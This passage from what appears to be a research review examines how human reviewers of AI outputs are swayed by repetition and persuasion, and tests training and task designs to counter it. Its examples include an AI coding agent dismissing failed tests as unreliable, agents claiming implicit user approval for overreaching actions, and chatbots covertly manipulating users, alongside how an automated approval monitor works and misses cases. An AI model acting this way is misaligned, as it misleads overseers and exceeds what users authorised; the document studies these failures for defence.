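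The most common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Another is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, so that they seem to belong together. Under either explanation, repetition can make a claim more believable even if no one argues for it.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for the inflated results of small studies. The effect was similar in size for true and false statements, but smaller for news headlines (0.17).

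Being careful or well informed doesn't reliably prevent repetition from making a claim seem truer. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect persisted even when participants had an incentive to be accurate or already knew the relevant facts. Bowes and Fazio (2026) note in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements* that the effect also occurs with highly implausible claims and after delays of up to a month.

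### Two experiments with working moderators

In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs several of the researchers. The moderators worked mostly in India and the Philippines, had been with the company for at least three months, and took part during their shifts.

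In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After filling in some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a six-point scale. On average, they rated the repeated headlines 0.10 points higher than the new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Lin and colleagues describe this as a 7.1% increase, which is correct as a proportion, but the difference is only 3.2 percentage points.

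Repetition raised belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts, and moderators still rated true headlines about 0.66 points higher than false ones. This looks like a change in criterion rather than in sensitivity. A shift of the same size would raise a reviewer's miss rate from 20% of flaws to about 22%. That increase is small, but the moderators had seen each repeated headline only once before.

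When the moderators first saw the headlines, they were asked how interesting each one was, which they aren't asked at work. They might have been more sceptical if they had been deciding whether to remove the posts. The experiment shows that professional moderators are susceptible to the effect, but it doesn't measure how much of the effect their ordinary work produces.

Lin and colleagues next tested whether judging accuracy from the start protects people. They ran the experiment with 997 members of the public in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, and then with 239 moderators who had not taken part before. When participants first saw the headlines, some rated how interesting each one was and others rated how accurate it was. Everyone then rated the accuracy of old and new headlines. The table shows the change in accuracy ratings for false headlines that participants had already seen.

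| Participants | Rated interest first | Rated accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Public, India | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Public, Philippines | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| Moderators | +0.09 | about −0.06 |

The last figure is calculated from the reported difference between the two groups of moderators. In all three samples, judging accuracy first removed the rise in belief and may have turned it into a slight fall.

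The evidence is weaker for moderators than for the public. The 95% interval for the benefit among moderators ran from 0.02 to 0.28 points, so the true benefit could be very small. Fifty of the 289 moderators recruited dropped out, and the researchers don't know which group they were in. The group that judged accuracy ended up with 105 people, compared with 134 in the other group, so more of its members may have quit. Lin and colleagues found no sign of uneven dropout among the public, which makes the possible imbalance among moderators less worrying.

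Participants who judged accuracy twice also used the same six-point scale both times, so some may have repeated their first answer. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, used a different scale the second time to prevent this. In the larger of their two experiments, with 403 Americans, people who had first rated how interesting the headlines were later rated repeated false headlines 2.28 out of 4 for accuracy and new ones 2.07. Those who had first rated truthfulness gave them 2.18 and 2.17. Copying earlier answers therefore can't fully explain why judging accuracy first reduces the effect of repetition.

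### Judging truth and judging rule violations

A person who asks whether a claim is true has to search their memory for what they know about it. If they conclude it's false, they can remember that when they see it again, and they have less need to rely on how familiar it feels. This fits an experiment by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, summarised by Calvillo and Smelter, in which judging truthfulness first eliminated the effect only when people knew enough to recognise the false statements.

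The protection may therefore be weakest for reviewers who know little about the subject, who need it most. A programmer who knows a software library can reject an AI's false claim about it and will probably keep rejecting it, but one who has never used the library may rate the claim "probably true" and get no protection from having considered it.

Moderators often decide whether a post contains hate speech or breaks a rule on nudity, which they can do without judging whether its claims are true. In the pooled studies, the illusory truth effect depended on what people did when they first encountered a claim. It was 0.10 standard deviations when they judged the claim's truth, 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, and 0.47 when they only read or listened. Checking a post for hate speech resembles the unrelated tasks, so it may give little protection against the effect. However, none of these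 experiments tested a policy question, and some policies, such as a ban on medical misinformation, require moderators to judge truth.

Reviewers of AI outputs face similar questions. A rater who marks which of two answers is more polite may never consider whether either is correct, and an approver who chooses "allow" or "refuse" may not consider whether the agent's stated reason is true. Asking them directly whether the main claim is accurate would be an easy change.

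It is less clear how often to ask moderators to judge accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggest asking occasionally, and point out that accuracy prompts also reduce the sharing of misinformation in other experiments. But their own participants judged the accuracy of every headline in the first set and took the final test soon afterwards, in the same session. According to Ye and colleagues, the protection seems to disappear after about two days, so a reviewer would probably have to judge a claim again if it reappeared months later.

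### Sixteen encounters in 15 days

A moderator may see a popular rumour dozens of times. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel tested how belief grows with repetition by texting people during their daily lives. For 15 days, participants received five trivia statements a day and replied with how interesting they found each one. On day 16, they rated the truth of ten statements on a six-point scale. Counting this final survey, they had seen each statement 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

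Fazio and colleagues found that 435 people's truth ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of times they had seen a statement. Early repetitions mattered most, but belief was still growing at 16 views. They describe the slope as 0.25 points per unit of the natural logarithm, which gives a total rise of about 0.7 points from 1 view to 16. Their coding of the variable implies 0.25 points per doubling, or about 1 point in all. Either rise is large compared with the 0.93-point gap between true and false statements.

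Spacing the repetitions several days apart rather than on consecutive days made no detectable difference. People who judge a claim's truth each time they see it may respond differently. In an older study by Arkes and colleagues, belief stopped growing after a few weekly repetitions, and Fazio and colleagues suggest this was because participants rated the truth of the statements at every session.

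In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron applied the method used for trivia to false headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics firm harming animals. The 607 participants rated repeated headlines 51.1 out of 100 for truth and new ones 47.3. Belief grew much more slowly with each repetition than it had for trivia, which people have little reason to doubt.

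Repetition also softened moral judgement. Participants rated the wrongdoing in repeated headlines at 79.4 out of 100 for how unethical it was, compared with 80.9 in new ones. The difference was tiny, and participants still condemned the behaviour strongly. They were less angry about the repeated cases, which statistically accounted for much of the difference. Pillai and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which people found it less unethical to publish and share a fake headline they had seen before, even when it was labelled false. A reviewer could therefore know that a recurring claim is false and still come to treat it as a minor fault.

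### Distress, emotional blunting and judgement

Fifteen days is short compared with a moderator's time in the job. Longer studies of moderators have mostly measured how they feel. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, surveyed 311 TaskUs moderators in their first three months and again after five to ten months. Of these, 131 completed a third survey after 11 to 16 months. All had access to a resilience training programme.

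Among those 131 moderators, the average score for secondary traumatic stress (distress caused by other people's trauma) rose from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, a change that could be due to chance. Burnout rose slightly, from 16.9 to 18.0, and satisfaction from helping others fell from 45.2 to 43.6. The researchers all worked for TaskUs, and they had no comparison group without the programme. They also couldn't tell how many of the missing 180 moderators had quit, so the people most affected may have left before the third survey.

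Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at another company and found moderate to severe distress in 24%. Those who saw distressing content daily scored nearly five points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than monthly. The survey ran only once, so it can't show whether anyone's distress increased over time.

Distress is different from emotional blunting, in which people stop reacting to what they see. Spence and DeMarco cite interviews in which moderators described cynicism, desensitisation and detachment. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares moderators with people who deliberately provoke AI systems into harmful behaviour. It describes desensitisation as a natural way of adapting to the work, so by its account a blunted moderator may be coping fairly well.

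None of these surveys measured whether moderators' decisions got worse. Moderators may still apply every rule correctly when distressed, or become less attentive while feeling fine. Employers have good reasons to monitor wellbeing, but they can't use the scores to judge whether their moderators are still accurate.

Blunting probably matters most when a decision depends partly on feeling, as when a rater scores how cruel or offensive an answer is. Someone who has read ten thousand insults may score the next one too leniently. But raters may also become stricter, since people in experiments by Levari and colleagues widened their idea of a harmful case when such cases became rare. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much harmful material the rater still sees. Blunting should matter much less for a code reviewer, who needs no emotional reaction to notice that a program fails to account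 for refunds.

The study by Lin and colleagues, like the text-message studies, measured short exposures and did not track moderators' decisions over time. Adjusting for job experience hardly changed its estimate, but that doesn't show whether moderators become more or less susceptible over the years.

### Familiar claims in AI outputs

An AI system can easily repeat itself, because one model produces all the outputs a reviewer sees. Suppose a coding agent often explains a failed test by writing that the test is unreliable and safe to ignore. A reviewer who has read this explanation 50 times may find it more plausible than a new colleague does, even if nobody has checked it. Varying the wording probably wouldn't prevent this. In the pooled studies, the effect was at least as large when the second statement paraphrased the first as when it repeated it exactly, although few experiments tested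 this.

Reviewers with varied work should be much less affected. Someone who rates answers about tax law, cooking and medieval history rarely sees the same claim twice, and these experiments provide no evidence that reading many different claims makes a new one more believable. The risk is greatest in narrow, repetitive jobs where the model keeps making the same mistake.

Repetition could also make the persuasion gap look small even when an excuse has worked, because a veteran who has read the excuse 50 times may supply it from memory when an output comes without it. An employer could check for this by attaching either a familiar excuse or a new one of similar quality to the same flawed outputs. If veterans accepted the familiar excuse more often and new reviewers didn't, repetition would be the likely cause.

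Once an organisation knows that a recurring claim is false, it should tell its reviewers. In the pooled experiments, people who learned that a statement was false when they first saw it, or soon afterwards, later rated it as slightly less true than new statements. Corrective feedback seemed to work far better than labels such as "disputed", though this comparison relies on only a few results for each method. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

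## Experiments on teaching resistance to persuasion and how long it lasts

A general warning may do little on its own, but psychologists have had more success when they combine it with an example of what to resist. McGuire and Papageorgis published the first experiment of this kind in 1961, and it gave rise to inoculation theory, which is named after vaccination. An inoculation lesson warns people that someone may attack a belief they hold, then shows them a weakened version of the attack and refutes it. The warning should motivate people to defend the belief, and the refutation gives them arguments to use.

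McGuire and Papageorgis chose beliefs that hardly anyone questions because they thought people who have never heard an objection are badly prepared for one. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the experiment with 679 Dutch students, using the beliefs that antibiotics have been of great benefit and that investing in education is important. Some students read essays that raised objections and refuted them, others read essays with only supporting arguments, and a control group read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read a strong attack on both beliefs.

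On a 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 in the control group and 2.40 among students who had read supporting arguments. Inoculation prevented about a third of the decline, and supporting arguments prevented none. The benefit is a little smaller than it looks, because inoculated students had slightly weaker beliefs than the control group before the attack. Afterwards, their belief was only 0.60 points higher than the control group's.

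For comparison, Fransen and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation increased resistance by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations compared with no treatment, and about 0.2 compared with supporting arguments.

### Refuting a claim or recognising a tactic

McGuire's method protects one belief at a time. A company could use it if its coding agent kept dismissing failed tests as unreliable. The company would show reviewers this excuse and explain how to find out whether the test or the code was at fault.

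But a reviewer who sees a new output often has no belief about it to protect. Later researchers have therefore taught people to recognise a tactic, such as emotional language, whatever the topic. Fransen and colleagues consider this a different process from McGuire's, and warn that people who know a message is misleading may still be influenced by it. Lessons about tactics apply more widely than lessons about specific claims, but another meta-analysis, cited in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), suggests that they have smaller effects.

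### What remains after a month

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 Americans to compare how long the effects of three kinds of lesson last. The first was a text that stated the scientific consensus on climate change and refuted a misleading petition against it. The second was a game called Bad News, in which players spread fake news and learned six common tactics. The third was a 30-second video about how emotional language misleads people.

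The table gives the effect of each lesson in standard deviations, compared with people who didn't receive it. The video figures come from the last of three video experiments. Participants in the booster groups got a second lesson eight or nine days after the first.

| Format | Same day | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
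| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (may be chance) | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |
| Video (last experiment) | 0.30 | not tested in this experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half of its effect in eight days and more than 60% in 29. This loss was unusually early, since Banas and Rains had found that protection declined only after about two weeks. The effects of phishing training also faded much more slowly, over months.

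Even the text's remaining effect may overstate people's resistance to persuasion. After reading the petition, participants estimated what share of climate scientists believe humans are causing global warming. The lesson had covered this point, so participants could do well by remembering it, even if they were no better at spotting a misleading petition.

A booster that repeated the text seemed to help, but the difference between one lesson and two could be due to chance. A booster that used a five-minute version of the game improved people's memory of the original lesson but did not reliably restore their resistance. The game experiment had about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

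The best result came from a video that repeated the explanation of emotional language but left out the original's warnings and emotional music. Its effect at 29 days was 0.44, compared with 0.23 for people who got no booster. By a rough calculation, that difference is three times its standard error. Showing the original video again gave 0.25, hardly better than no booster. These figures come from the 2,220 people who completed all three sessions, after 60% had dropped out.

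### Tests that work as boosters

In the last video experiment, everyone rated a set of social media posts straight after the first video, and this test may itself have helped them remember the lesson. In an earlier video experiment, the people tested later had not taken an immediate test, and the effect was no longer reliable after two weeks. Maertens and colleagues therefore count the immediate test as a kind of booster.

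Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, examined whether an immediate test helps a lesson last. Some participants took a test right after a video, while others took their first test 48 hours later. At 48 hours, the video's effect was 0.42 standard deviations in people who had taken the immediate test and 0.01 in those who hadn't. The researchers found much the same with a game. Whether people retained the lesson for two days seems to have depended on applying it once.

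Two earlier experiments on the game Bad News differed in how often players rated headlines. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* reports that the game's effect lasted at least three months when players rated headlines at regular intervals. In the second experiment, players rated headlines right after the game and then not again for two months, by which time the effect was no longer reliable.

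With regular tests, players' ratings of fake news fell by 0.53 points more than the control group's, both straight after the game and three months later. Without regular tests, this difference shrank from about 0.42 points to 0.15. These figures are calculated from the average ratings in Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two experiments involved different people. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a systematic review, also concludes that lasting effects depend on repetition and regular testing, but it relies heavily on the same experiments.

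Because testing itself can help maintain resistance, a study that tests people repeatedly will overestimate how long a lesson lasts on its own. Employers could use this effect by planting errors defended by misleading arguments in a reviewer's work, which could both measure the reviewer's resistance and help maintain it. Ordinary work may not provide this practice, since a reviewer who learns to spot a tactic may not see another flawed output that uses it for weeks.

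### Whether people simply forget the lesson

Maertens and colleagues think protection fades mainly because people forget what they learned. In their experiments, people who scored higher on a quiz about the lesson also resisted misinformation better. Boosters that repeated the content improved quiz scores but not people's stated motivation to resist. Protection also declined quickly at first and then more slowly, as memories generally do.

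Some of their results fit this explanation badly. Showing the original video again improved memory slightly more than the successful booster did (0.33 standard deviations versus 0.27), but it barely improved resistance. The game booster also improved memory but did not reliably improve resistance. People who remember a lesson well may also be more attentive in general, which could explain why they resist misinformation better.

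The researchers tried to test motivation separately, with a booster video that warned of the threat but taught nothing. The video didn't raise motivation, so the experiment can't show whether greater motivation would have helped. Forgetting probably explains some of the decline, but a reviewer who can still list the tactics from training won't necessarily notice them in an AI's argument.

### Playing the part of a language model

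The lessons described so far dealt with misinformation in news and on social media. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a lesson against an AI persuader. In their 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers, and then pick the better of two answers to earn a reward. The tutorial also teaches persuasion directly. For example, players produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

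The study randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third helped people book hotels while promoting some as "featured".

Across the three chatbots, the tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the untrained participants were persuaded, about 37% of the trained ones would be. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in odds is 4% to 65%, so the true benefit could be very small. Participants also knew they wouldn't really pay anything.

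It isn't clear which part of the tutorial helped. Trained participants rated their own understanding of AI more highly, but this didn't explain their greater resistance. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. The lessons on persuasion tactics may account for most of the effect, in which case the role-play was just an engaging way to deliver them. Comparing this tutorial with one that taught only the tactics would help settle the question.

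Fan and colleagues had participants interact with the chatbot soon after the tutorial and didn't test them again later, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit would last until the following week. The 48-hour results from Capewell and colleagues are a reason not to assume it would.

In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes longer training against "disempowerment", in which conversations with an AI distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Students would see AI systems fail in tasks with gradually rising stakes, and practise deciding whether to accept an answer, verify it or ask an expert. Komissarov expects students to move from enthusiasm through disillusionment to well-judged trust, and argues that being fooled by an AI teaches people more than hearing that it makes mistakes.

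This is still a proposal. Komissarov reports only informal observations from teaching and says nobody has tested inoculation against this kind of AI influence. The argument rests partly on McGuire's finding that supporting arguments protect people poorly, but that finding doesn't show that warnings about AI mistakes fail, because such warnings aren't supporting arguments in McGuire's sense. Being fooled doesn't reliably teach people to resist, either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, most students who had just learned that an adviser was wrong four times in a row still followed it on the fifth question.

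### Whether training makes people reject sound arguments too

Training that makes people suspicious of everything will lead them to resist sound arguments as well as misleading ones. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's argument that inoculation studies counted how many more false stories people caught without allowing for how many more true stories they rejected. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed existing studies of inoculation games, they found that players had become more willing to call any headline false (a lower c, in signal detection terms) but no better at telling true from false (an unchanged d′).

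The Bad News ratings lend some support to this worry. In the first experiment, players rated fake news 0.61 points lower after the game, but they also rated real news 0.41 points lower. The gap between the two grew by only 0.20 points, compared with 0.10 in the control group. The researchers consider the real-news ratings unreliable because the experiment used so few real headlines, and they cite a related study in which ratings of real news rose. In the second experiment, ratings of real news had fully recovered after two months, while ratings of fake news were still somewhat lower than before the game. General suspicion may therefore wear off sooner than distrust of fake news.

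These averages can't establish whether people got better at telling true items from false ones. Higham points out that average ratings of true and false items can move further apart just because people have changed how they use the scale, and recommends signal detection measures instead.

Researchers who support inoculation have since used the kind of method the critics asked for. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both consistently improved people's ability to tell good content from bad. One of the researchers, van der Linden, helped develop Bad News, but the analysis's size and method make it good evidence against the claim that inoculation only produces distrust. Training could still lower c while raising d′,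 so an employer would need to measure both.

LLMimic hasn't had a comparable test. Trained participants were less likely than untrained ones to go along with any of the three chatbots, including the one collecting for charity, and Fan and colleagues accept that the tutorial may build resistance to all persuasion. They see signs of discernment in trained participants' higher truthfulness ratings for the hotel chatbot, but this is weak evidence because that chatbot was steering people towards featured hotels. None of the three tasks had a right answer, so d′ and c can't be calculated from the study.

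A lower c can still be worthwhile for a reviewer like Ana, who had become reluctant to reject, but training that only makes reviewers more distrustful can look as if it has reduced persuasion. Carla, from the same example, rejected 80% of flawed outputs without the AI's argument and 60% with it. Suppose training only lowers her cut-off by half a standard deviation. She now rejects 91% of flawed outputs without the argument and 77% with it, so her persuasion gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. But the argument sways her judgement of each output as much as before, and she rejects 22% of sound outputs instead of 10%. A trial of such training therefore has to include sound outputs, with and without arguments, or researchers may mistake general distrust for resistance to persuasion.

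### Lessons that go out of date

Training could become less protective, even for reviewers who remember it perfectly, if the model changes how it persuades. For example, training might halve the rate at which reviewers accept flawed outputs defended with flattery, from 40% to 20%, but leave the rate at 40% for those defended with invented statistics. If the model uses flattery for 80% of its flawed outputs and invented statistics for the rest, reviewers accept 24% of them overall. If a new version reverses these proportions, they accept 36%, and most of the benefit is lost.

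Training on human approval could push a model toward kinds of persuasion that reviewers haven't learned to resist. If reviewers learn to reject flattery and their decisions feed into the next round of training, the model gets rewarded for whatever arguments they still accept. Misinformation on social media changes too, but the people who write it don't usually get a score from every reader.

Lessons about tactics should go out of date more slowly than refutations of single claims. Maertens and colleagues found that people could apply the video's lesson to posts they hadn't seen. However, a lesson on emotional language gives no protection against an AI that persuades with dozens of calmly worded claims.

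An employer can find out whether reviewers have forgotten a lesson or the lesson has become obsolete by testing them on flawed outputs, some defended with old arguments and some with new ones. If they do badly on both, they probably need a booster. If they still resist the old arguments but accept the new ones, repeating the lesson won't help, and they need a new one with examples from the current model.

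## Tests of changes to the review task

Training is meant to change the reviewers, and its effects can fade or go out of date. An organisation can also change the task by altering what reviewers see, when they decide and how long they work. The table sorts these measures by what they change and grades the evidence that each one helps people judge AI outputs.

| What changes | Measure | Evidence |
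|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | Hiding the AI's argument | Promising but indirect |
| When the reviewer first judges | Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Mixed |
| What the reviewer knows about the AI's tactics | Labels and warnings during a conversation | Good within one session, untested beyond it |
| When someone decides on permission | Rules written by users in advance | Negative in one small trial |
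| How and when prompts appear | Varied or better-timed warnings | Indirect, from computer security |
| Working time and tasks | Breaks and rotation | Mixed for breaks, thin for rotation |

### Hiding the AI's argument

Anthropic says the automated check that can replace human approvers in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the exact commands it would run), but not the agent's own prose or the results its tools return. The engineers removed the prose so that the agent's rationalisations, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved an action, couldn't sway the decision. They removed the tool results because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

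Anthropic also tested the check with other combinations. With the prose and tool results put back, it did worse on a set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. With only the commands, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. A reviewer seems to need the original request, even if the agent's case for its action does more harm than good. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. It also restored the prose and tool results together, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from persuasion and how much, if any, came from having a longer record to judge.

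The final version missed 17% of 52 actions that overstepped and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.6. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Hiding the agent's prose can't prevent that mistake. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test left out overstepping actions that nobody caught.

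These results concern an AI reviewer. The best evidence that hiding arguments would help people comes from the adviser experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which students accepted wrong answers 27 points less often, on average, after a bare hint than after a conversation. But hiding arguments would not have helped the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues, because the programs that misled them came with no argument. A command shown without an explanation can also give a person too little information to judge its risk.

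Some explanations are also useful. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. This suggests keeping whatever makes an output easier to check, such as a line number, a source or a test that anyone can rerun, and removing assurances that the output is safe or that the user wanted it. A separate program could describe each action in neutral words, as the prompts in Yan's experiment did. Code reviewers would be harder to shield, because an agent can put its argument in code comments.

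### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers could also record a decision before reading the AI's argument. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people at the moment of decision to make them think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of it on online workers. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested an answer and explained it.

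Some participants made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise that choice. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion immediately or had no AI. The study analysed 199 people in all.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
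| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient for about 72% of meals if they saw its suggestion at once, and for about 67% with forcing. If we treat participants as reviewers who accept or reject suggestions, forcing made them slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and readier to reject both (c fell from about 0.5 to 0.2). When the AI was wrong, participants with forcing still did far worse than people who had never seen its suggestion.

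The three forms of forcing gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement ingredient, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but their wish to use them averaged 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the ordinary designs, a difference that could be chance. These ratings don't clearly support the claim in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that participants disliked the forcing designs. More worryingly, people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses its review software by user satisfaction could end up with the version that catches fewer errors. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva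 suggests in the same article that professionals in high-stakes work may accept the extra effort, while consumers tend to abandon systems that demand it.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third did both. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed outputs than people who considered changes, but no group clearly did better than people who got no questions. Participants nevertheless rated the questions about changes as more helpful. (The paper's statistical model ranks the groups' accuracy in the opposite order from its raw results. It also reverses the order of the easy and hard tasks, so the researchers may have coded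 the outcome backwards.)

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another experiment, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. A forcing question probably has to draw attention to the specific error. The accuracy prompts tested on content moderators may have worked partly because they drew attention to whether a claim was true, which was the question that mattered.

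Having reviewers record a decision before they read the argument also lets an organisation measure persuasion. If they reject 80% of flawed outputs before reading it and 60% afterwards, the argument is making their decisions worse. The measure may understate the effect, since people don't like to reverse a decision they have just written down. It also requires reviewers who can form their own view rather than guess.

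### Pointing out manipulative tactics

If reviewers have to read an AI's arguments, software could warn them about the tactics it uses. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested such warnings on 488 American adults. Each asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, and the chatbot secretly tried to steer them towards something harmful.

After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. The DISARM interface then labelled each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the tactic named and the hidden aim explained.

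Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without the DISARM interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points, so DISARM could have prevented between half of the shift and all of it.

This is a large effect, but it came from one conversation of seven to ten messages, with labels that no employer could produce. The researchers made the chatbot choose its tactic before it wrote each reply and took the labels from that plan, which wouldn't exist for a model that misleads people by accident. When they had a language model label replies from the text alone, its agreement with human judges rarely exceeded chance, and the two humans agreed only moderately with each other.

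Smith and colleagues also tested the notice, the labels and the explanations together, so the single warning that the chatbot could be manipulative may account for much of the benefit. Since every participant had a manipulative chatbot, the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected honest advice too. Participants who saw the labels came to think worse of the chatbot, but their intention to follow its advice fell by less than their opinion of its ethics.

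Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied 150 people, in five groups, as they planned a trip and prepared a presentation with an AI. A working classifier detected five kinds of manipulation, such as flattery and bias towards a brand. People who got no help followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those who got a warning at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%. People who got the warning and also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which wasn't clearly different from either of those rates. Briefing people beforehand didn't clearly help.

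Participants could flag replies they thought were manipulative, but 80% never did, even though each conversation was designed to contain several manipulative replies. The people who got simple warnings therefore resisted more without getting noticeably better at spotting manipulation themselves. If such warnings work this way, reviewers would probably need them permanently, and their effect would depend on whether reviewers keep reading them.

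### Deciding on permissions in advance

Approvers could avoid some persuasion and fatigue by making decisions before the agent asks. Yan tested this in a simulated day of 18 actions. One group judged every action and blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. Another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask each time, or never do it.

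People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who judged case by case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan recruited some of the rule writers after random assignment ended. Among the 94 people from the randomised phase, the difference was 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules, and the interval is wide (9.8 to 40.2).

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions the rules were meant to settle. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who judged every action. Some of that difference comes from selection, because participants who had chosen "never" weren't asked. Selection can't explain the main result, though, because that result includes every instance of overreach, even those a rule blocked automatically. Perhaps setting rules made people feel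 they had already protected themselves, but the experiment didn't test this.

The trial is better evidence against offering "ask" as a comfortable middle option than against fixed limits. Every attempt to read private information went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked all of them without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", but they didn't know what the agent would try to read. A company that has seen a thousand of its agent's requests could choose its limits with much more confidence.

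Yan also tested a filter, in which an AI model approved eight harmless actions by itself and sent the other ten to the 44 participants in this group. This raised the share of overreach among the prompts from 39% to 70%, which should have weakened any low-prevalence effect. Participants still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, so it isn't safe to assume that people will read ten prompts more carefully than eighteen. Removing harmless prompts may help more when an approver sees one dangerous command in a thousand, since 39% was already an unusually high base rate.

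### Varying and timing the prompts

Approvers who have stopped reading prompts, as many of the testers in Anthropic's planted-command test may have done, might start reading them again if the prompts looked different. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on computer security warnings in which varying a warning's appearance slowed habituation. They also cite a brain-imaging study of warnings that interrupted another task. The two tasks interfered with each other, and people often disregarded the warning, but they disregarded it much less when it appeared at a better moment. In another experiment, designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

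Better timing looks easy to apply to AI agents. For example, a coding agent could hold non-urgent requests until the user stops typing. Varying a prompt's appearance is less promising by itself, because it can draw a reviewer's attention back without telling them more about the command.

Varying the appearance by risk would be more useful, with a distinct format for commands that delete or send data. The software would have to recognise risky commands, and users might stop reading commands shown in the ordinary format. An organisation would have to test whether users then miss more of the dangerous commands that the software fails to mark.

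### Breaks, rotation and other recommendations

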